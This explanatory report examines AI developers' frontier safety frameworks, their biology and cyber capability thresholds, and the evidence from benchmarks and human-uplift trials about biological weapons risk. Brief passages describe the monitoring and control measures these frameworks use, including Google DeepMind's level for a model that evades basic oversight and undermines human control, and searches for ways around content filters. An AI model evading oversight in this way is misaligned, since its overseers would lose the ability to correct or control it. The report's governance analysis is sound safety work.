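# Should AI Safety Thresholds Change as Models Gain Biological and Cyber Capability?

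## How safety thresholds work

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will watch for in its most advanced models and explains what it will do when they appear. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, first proposed such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. Google DeepMind became the third large developer to adopt one in May 2024, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The frameworks are voluntary, and OpenAI (2026) covers the duties that laws in California and the European Union now impose in a separate document.

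A framework centres on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. They include filters on what it will answer, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and protection of its weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy).

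Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. People therefore disagree about what should count as crossing a threshold. They also disagree about whether developers should change the thresholds now that models are reaching them, and if so, whether to make them stricter, looser or simply clearer.

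### If-then commitments

A safety threshold is the condition in a promise that a developer makes. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or developing it further.

Setting a safety threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defining each threshold as the minimum capabilities a model would need for one of them. The company's staff then test new models against that definition. A model below the threshold is considered acceptable to release with respect to that harm because it can't contribute much to it. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the danger down. OpenAI's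 *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same shift. OpenAI had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, but it expected to need reliable safeguards soon.

The arrangement lets developers avoid heavy safeguards while models are weak, and it commits them to a response before they have a finished product waiting for release. Developers test at intervals, and a model's abilities can grow between tests, so the tests need a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy called for testing every three months, with a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. In October 2024 the company moved to a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's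 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the company dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", set to go off when a model might reach the real threshold before its next assessment.

OpenAI's model Astra publicly tested one of these promises. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the more severe of its two thresholds. For a model at that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but eleven days after the announcement, its *Pacing model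 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and tightened the isolation of all work on Astra. It attributed these steps to the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. The published commitment was incomplete when OpenAI needed it, and the company worked out much of its response during those weeks.

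### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
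| Levels | One threshold per danger, no common scale | High and Critical for each danger | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in two areas |
| Response to crossing | A company plan, and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable; at critical levels a safety case too |
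| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

In the table, a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Google DeepMind added the lower tier in its column, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026 to capture risks that are significant but not severe. One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on that smaller scale. The other covers a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. A year earlier, OpenAI had instead removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework because, it said, they had played no part in its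 decisions.

Developers use their own judgement to decide which dangers need thresholds, and their lists differ. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, the harm is severe, it is new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and it is either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI applied those criteria when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind keeps an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's list does not include cyber attacks, although OpenAI has declared its highest threshold crossed in that area.

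The companies differ more in how firmly they bind themselves. OpenAI requires itself to respond when a model reaches High or Critical, but allows for adjustment if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide measures alone. It still attaches firmer consequences to its automated AI research threshold. A model that crosses this threshold (roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress) counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic then publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller text and comment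 publicly. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

All three companies decide internally whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's text mainly for this and for what it considers a thin governance section. The same criticism applies to OpenAI, where outside experts may contribute evidence but leadership decides, and largely to Anthropic, whose outside reviewers comment on the decision but don't make it.

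### How the meaning of "safety level" moved

Anthropic has used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) to mean different things in documents from different years. In the 2023 policy, an ASL was both a class of model and the safeguards for that class. Calling a model ASL-2 therefore made a claim about both how dangerous it was and how well Anthropic protected it.

In October 2024, Anthropic separated capability thresholds from safeguards. An AI Safety Level (ASL) now meant only a group of safeguards, and the capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Anthropic said this let it match safeguards to specific capabilities rather than to broad classes of model. In March 2025, it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

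The February 2026 rewrite went further. It no longer lists controls in advance for more capable future models, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue about its systems and which attackers the argument has to cover, so there is no fixed set of ASL-4 controls for the next model. Anthropic still uses ASL as a label for safeguards it has in place today. For example, its "ASL-3 protections" to prevent its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons combine automated filters on conversations, exemptions for vetted users, continual searches for ways around the filters, and security controls.

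Even the protections required at a named level have changed. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to keep out sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The same label on two models a year apart is therefore weak evidence that both have the same protections.

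### The parts of a threshold

A threshold for misuse has four parts: who gets help, what the help lets them do, how much harm follows, and what baseline the help is compared with. Developers define each part differently, so a model with the same test results can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

The people a model is assumed to help vary widely between thresholds. For known weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. This choice also determines much of the developer's response, because the people a model would help are among those who might steal it. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models that help poorly or moderately resourced groups make progress towards such weapons,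 reasoning that these groups could hardly break into Google. Anthropic recommends much stricter security for its novel-weapons threshold, roughly the fourth of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, because a well-funded team might be able to steal the model.

The help a threshold describes can range from a significant contribution to doing the whole job. Some thresholds don't require the model to be helping anyone. OpenAI's definition covers both what a model might help someone do and what it might do on its own, such as attacking computer systems.

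OpenAI quantifies harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is far higher, referring to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Thresholds for misuse concern uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other resources available. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline, which defines what those other resources include. For biological help, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's assumes a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in this way captures accumulated change. If the baseline moved forward each year to include the latest public models, each new model would add only a little, and total uplift could grow large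 without any single model crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline can't show how much difference withholding one particular model would make once similar models are on the market. Which risk a developer should answer for is a separate question.

### Capabilities, outcomes and test scores

People speak of a model "crossing a threshold" in three senses. A capability threshold describes what a model can do or enable. An outcome threshold describes a change in the world. A test score is a measurable proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly.

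Google DeepMind has one capability threshold and one outcome threshold for AI research. A model reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the "acceleration" level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI includes both kinds in its Critical threshold for self-improvement, calling the capability a leading indicator and the outcome a lagging one. Developers can test for a capability before it has had any effect, but the test may mislead them. An outcome is harder to dispute, but by the time developers can observe it, the time to prepare has passed.

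Google's misuse thresholds combine capability and risk, since they require uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply them, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Laboratory tests of the model don't provide either number.

Test scores help companies judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, but they do not settle the question. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability in question. Its Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the safety threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies and probing by experts. Google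 DeepMind's alert thresholds work similarly. If a model reaches one but the company judges that it is still far from the safety threshold, the company may raise the alert threshold. Whether this loosens the safety standard depends entirely on the quality of the further analysis, because the alert threshold is separate from the safety threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they might miss new dangers or trigger too early. It instead asked its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The current policy has no detailed list of decisive tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

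Under OpenAI's procedure, low scores on quick tests can be enough to conclude that a model is below a threshold, since a model that fails easy questions about a dangerous task is unlikely to be much help with the task itself. A high score only leads to further investigation, because a model may answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. When models were weak, most scores were low and therefore informative. As models come to score near the top of test after test, quick tests are no longer enough, and the decision depends on studies that are slower, more expensive and much fewer.

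## What biology tests show about real-world danger

People use biology tests to support four claims about a model. The weakest is that it answers biology questions correctly. A stronger claim is that its advice would help someone with their particular problem. The third, stronger still, is uplift in the laboratory, meaning that people get further there with the model than with the internet alone. The claim that matters most for safety is that the model raises the chance of a catastrophe.

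A model could have the knowledge that biology tests measure without adding to real-world danger. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares these tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't predict how well someone will drive. A model that gets full marks in a driving theory test may still be poor at working out why a particular learner keeps stalling. Even if it is good at that, learners who use it may pass the practical test no more often than learners who watch free videos. And even if more of them do pass, the number of fatal crashes may not change, because that also depends on how many people drive recklessly.

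The same gaps exist in biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described access to information as only one part of the chain that leads to harm, and found no detailed theory or data on how better information changes the likelihood of an attack. It also judged that the public models of the time added little to what was already on the internet, but that judgment applies only to those models. Researchers can't test the danger directly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the continuing uncertainty partly to secrecy and to prohibitions on testing. Researchers therefore measure the earlier steps in the chain, while the later steps remain in dispute.

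### Knowledge tests

In 2025, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published the best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. More than half include images.

The scoring makes the test hard. Each question in tests of this kind offers four to ten statements, and an answer must pick out all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A random guess succeeds about one time in sixteen with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

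In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts. This showed that a general-purpose model could diagnose laboratory problems on paper better than most specialists working quickly and alone. But the model was not necessarily right most of the time, since a model can beat nearly every expert on a hard test and still get many questions wrong.

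METR wrote in February 2026 that models outperformed experts on most biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed a model called Beam among the best on the text-only part of the virology test. The report described the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge, which is a fair description of what its scores can show.

Many of the tests have also stopped distinguishing one model from another. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates from patterns of right and wrong answers how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak performers. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, but that a set of harder ones still does, and that recent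 models have improved mostly on those. A developer who reports only an overall score may therefore hide this improvement. Researchers think the harder tasks are relevant to real-world risk, but the scores alone cannot show whether they are.

Newer tests come closer to measuring how well a model can advise someone in a lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results from routine experiments in wet labs, where people handle real biological samples. These results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Older benchmarks often used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which are much tidier than what a person sees at the bench. A model that can interpret messy results is more likely to help someone who has them. However,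 the test scores only the model's interpretation of the data, and no person has to act on it.

In *SecureBio AI*, a review of their organisation's work in 2025, SecureBio staff members Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

### Novices at a desk

Unlike tests of a model alone, uplift studies compare people who have a model with similar people who don't, so they can show whether users gain knowledge from the model.

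Zhang and colleagues ran such a study entirely on computers, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, with either several leading models of 2025 or the internet alone. The people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also been scored on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

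The effect is large, but it starts from a low baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so assisted novices still got most answers wrong. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16, but the objection holds either way. The post also notes that the one task that directly tested dual-use ability, meaning ability with both peaceful and harmful applications, gave the noisiest results.

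The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best out of the models. A model's own score can therefore overstate what an untrained user will get from it today, but users may close that gap by learning to use the models better, even if the models don't change. Every task in the study ended with an answer on a screen, so the study cannot show what happens when someone has to carry out the answer by hand.

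### The laboratory trial

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" and that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it almost certainly meant the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund that trial, and the paper's acknowledgments include several Anthropic employees.

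Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters so that the filters would not mask their capabilities. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks, using low-risk materials. The three core tasks stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

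Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

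Finer measures lean towards some help:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Most successful core task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Estimate for a typical task, all data pooled | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

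A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The pooled estimate of the probability that AI helps is about 86%, but that estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team turned to that analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

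The trial could overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to set up a laboratory or run a whole project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Stronger models were also available by the time the results came out. In METR's account, one of the trial's co-authors warns that such studies measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the study.

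### Why good test scores did not carry over

The trial did not show whether novices lacked the hands-on skill to use good advice or the advice was worse than the test scores suggested. Some of the evidence supports the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people needed to see a technique done. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and their belief that it was helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

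In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio and RAND later found support for the other explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step that participants could do on a computer before starting one of the core tasks by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having a correct plan, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used one that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% instead of 21%, and inexperience with lab work was less of an obstacle than it had first appeared.

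The 41% is probably too high, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled at lab work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that hand skill alone held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong advice, that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the newer models handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Testing that prediction would take a new trial, because people who get past one obstacle may still be stopped by another.

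### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The main disagreement about AI and biological weapons is now over how much protection tacit knowledge gives, because a model that communicates in text can pass on only what can be written down.

Part of the difficulty is that "tacit knowledge" covers several things. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divided it into muscle memory, such as skill with a pipette; small adjustments that scientists could write down but usually don't; and knowledge that emerges when people from different fields combine what they know. The paper predicted that AI would have little effect on muscle memory but might well help with the other two.

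Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that the barrier to making biological weapons remains high. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet factory that received extensive written instructions and samples for a weapon designed at another institute. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon and needed the designers to come and work beside its staff. She argues that written instructions leave out some of what their writers know, and that people must adapt them to every new place. In her view, AI-generated instructions have the same weakness and can also contain errors that a novice cannot identify. She also argues that teams hold knowledge that no single member has, and that groups working in secret usually organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

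The best reply to this argument is that it treats easy and difficult skills as one barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but deny that every dangerous outcome requires it. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues expected one core task to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices without AI managed it. The Soviet case is also an imperfect guide to a lone attacker, because it concerned a state trying to manufacture weapons.

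But learning separate skills is different from combining them. In the same trial where novices picked up one skill in weeks, about 94% of them failed to complete three. Jia and colleagues point to the thousands of school students and amateurs who learn laboratory work, but most of those people have teachers, open communities and no need to hide.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give false reassurance because they rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate benchmarks. They break a technical project down into the elements that make it succeed and ask which of these a model can describe in words. They use the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance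 on a dangerous biological task. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons.

Their strongest point is that the burden of proof falls on assessors who treat "tacit knowledge" as a barrier. If those assessors cannot say which skill is missing, or why a model could not explain it, they are just hoping that something will stop the attacker. But the dialogues show only that a model can give good advice to experts who can recognise it, which is narrower than the conclusion drawn from them. A novice might not ask the right questions, notice an error or carry the work through, and many novices struggled with these things when Active Site tested them with later models.

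The evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is a real barrier and that parts of it are weakening at different speeds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot spot bad advice fits what Rodriguez and colleagues found in the notebooks. But novices will fail this way less often as models make fewer mistakes, even if the novices learn nothing. Manual skill still takes practice, and better text does little to supply the knowledge that members of a working team share. Assessors who rely on tacit knowledge as a safety barrier should therefore specify which kind they mean and check again when models improve.

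Machines might eventually supply some of the manual skill as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need. Human staff still built this one, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its failures, and the published work does not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

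### From laboratory success to catastrophe

Even a trial that found large uplift would not settle the last of the four claims. A catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one, materials, further stages of work, and a failure by everyone who might have stopped it. No experiment measures all of that, so the available numbers come from people's judgement.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the laboratory trial's results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. People who do this work every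 day apparently misjudged how hard it is for a beginner. This is a reason for caution when expert opinion is used to infer real-world danger from a test score.

Respondents also estimated how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who replied again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

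So a fivefold rise in laboratory success went with roughly a doubling of estimated risk. The respondents evidently thought that novice skill mattered but that other obstacles remained. These are opinions about a rare event from people who had just been badly wrong about something far easier to predict, so the 0.7% figure is not a measurement. But doubling even a small chance of 100,000 deaths is serious, and a developer would not need to be nearly certain of disaster to justify stronger safeguards.

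### What a pass allows a developer to conclude

When a model passes a knowledge test, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it knows too little about that subject. The developer can also reasonably expect the model to help someone who already has the training to ask good questions and reject bad answers. This is enough reason to start preparing safeguards. METR argues for starting early on practical grounds, because safeguards take months to build and a developer that waits until a trial reveals the danger may have nothing ready.

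Passing a biology test does not show that an untrained person could do the laboratory work with the model's help, so a pass alone cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold defined by how much it helps such people. It also does not measure the probability of an attack. The more often harmless models would pass the same test, the less a pass should raise a developer's estimate of the danger. Once nearly every leading model passes, the result provides little evidence about any one of them.

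The weak result of the 2025 trial applies only to novices using one summer's models on a particular set of tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit even for them. A developer cannot use it to dismiss a high test score from a 2026 model. It offers even less reassurance about trained scientists, whose work on novel weapons calls for separate exercises with experts. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. It attributes the shortage of such trials mainly to a lack of people able to run them, and proposes repeating them about every six months so that developers can check what their quicker tests mean.

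## Thresholds for known and for novel biological weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which require different evidence. CB-1 concerns people with modest training who want to make an existing kind of chemical or biological weapon, so trials with novices are relevant. CB-2 concerns well-funded scientific teams trying to create a new kind, and most of the evidence about it comes from exercises with experts. Anthropic treats its leading models as having crossed CB-1 and has not judged any of them to have crossed CB-2. But it rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released its assessment of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, so it matters whether the newer models would have crossed the earlier version.

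### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean

A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The definition gives no number of deaths or date for comparison, so the company has to decide how much help is significant and how much damage is catastrophic.

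A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical well-resourced team that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds). The model has crossed CB-2 if it lets the team do without that specialist at every stage, from designing a weapon to using it.

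The two thresholds assume attackers who lack different things. Many people have a science degree, but most of them would need a good deal of ordinary laboratory knowledge before they could make a dangerous weapon. A model that supplied this knowledge could add many potential attackers at once. A funded team with recent doctorates already has this knowledge. Any good research tool will give such a team some help, so a model's usefulness to the team is little evidence of danger. The danger depends on whether the model provides something the team could not otherwise get.

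This also explains why the baselines differ. CB-1 compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. CB-2 adds a comparison between the model and a human specialist. The harm in CB-2 is also larger, because very few teams of this kind exist and the threshold is meant for the rare case in which one of them causes a global disaster.

Well-funded attackers are also harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and it cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive weapons programmes. Work that could be misused can also have good uses. Research on snake venom, for example, led to a common drug for high blood pressure. Filters against known weapons can concentrate on a fairly well-defined set of subjects. Guarding against novel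 weapons means filtering more legitimate science, which hinders honest researchers more.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar division. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, a threshold close to CB-1, if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats.

The Critical threshold resembles CB-2 less closely. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a novel or legally controlled threat from start to finish without human involvement.

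A model that can't replace a leading specialist but lets one succeed at something previously too difficult could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which depends on what an expert can do with the model. It would not clearly meet CB-2, which depends on whether a team can manage without the expert. A model that ran an automated laboratory to make a known agent could also be Critical for OpenAI without reaching CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

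### How Anthropic rewrote CB-2

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described CB-2 in much the same terms as CB-1, but with a more capable attacker and a worse outcome. The May revision changed almost every part of that description, and the July version kept the new text.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps threat actors | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
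| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Work covered | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Every stage from design to deployment that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

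In its change log, Anthropic says only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision made some parts of the threshold easier to cross. A weapon no worse than COVID-19 now counts, whereas the old text required far more damage. Small improvements add up from one model to the next because the baseline is fixed. And a richer team brings more of its own resources, so the model has less to supply.

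By contrast, the requirement to substitute for an expert makes the threshold harder to meet, and it has mattered most for the models of 2026. A model can help a team significantly by reading papers, analysing data and saving weeks of work, yet still be a poor replacement for a leading scientist. Under the new text, such help doesn't meet the threshold unless the team could also do without the scientist.

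There are good reasons for this change. Under the old text, a developer might have had to count any model that was an excellent research assistant as crossing the threshold, since such a model helps expert teams by definition. The new text also gives assessors a definite standard for comparison, because they can ask leading specialists whether the model performs at their level.

But the new threshold depends on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If some teams already have the expertise and fail because the work takes too long, a model that makes them several times faster could add a lot of danger without replacing any of their experts. Because the threshold requires a model to cover the whole process, it could also exclude a model that equals the best specialists at one difficult stage but is mediocre at the rest. A team that was weak only at that stage would still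 gain what it needed.

### Why CB-1 is a precaution

Anthropic has applied its stronger protections for known weapons since 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. It has kept this cautious approach for newer models, including Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section is more cautious, saying that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the threshold. It explains that Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it did because it is generally more capable than earlier models treated the same way. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, while experts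 averaged 0.221. These results fit the more cautious account because, like other knowledge tests, these tests can't settle whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic says it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. This is reasonable for CB-1, because a firmer answer would not change what the company does. But the low estimate of risk then depends on the safeguards working, and they haven't always been switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself in August 2026. According to Webull, a trading platform that summarized the disclosure, the company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged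 that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic releases each model of this class in two forms. Fable, the public form, has stronger safeguards on biology and cyber security. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations Anthropic has vetted. To find out what the underlying model can do, assessors test Mythos and, for some exercises, a version trained to refuse almost nothing.

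In its *System Card* for Mythos 5 (9 June 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, mainly because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, though "with some uncertainty".

The automated tests alone would have suggested a different answer. In one, models had to predict how unfamiliar genetic sequences behaved and then design better ones. Anthropic compared their results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of this group at design and above the 90th at prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human. In a second test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Using only its own reasoning,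 it did better than a specialised protein model applied in a simple way. Anthropic regards both skills as necessary for designing new biological sequences but not sufficient for CB-2.

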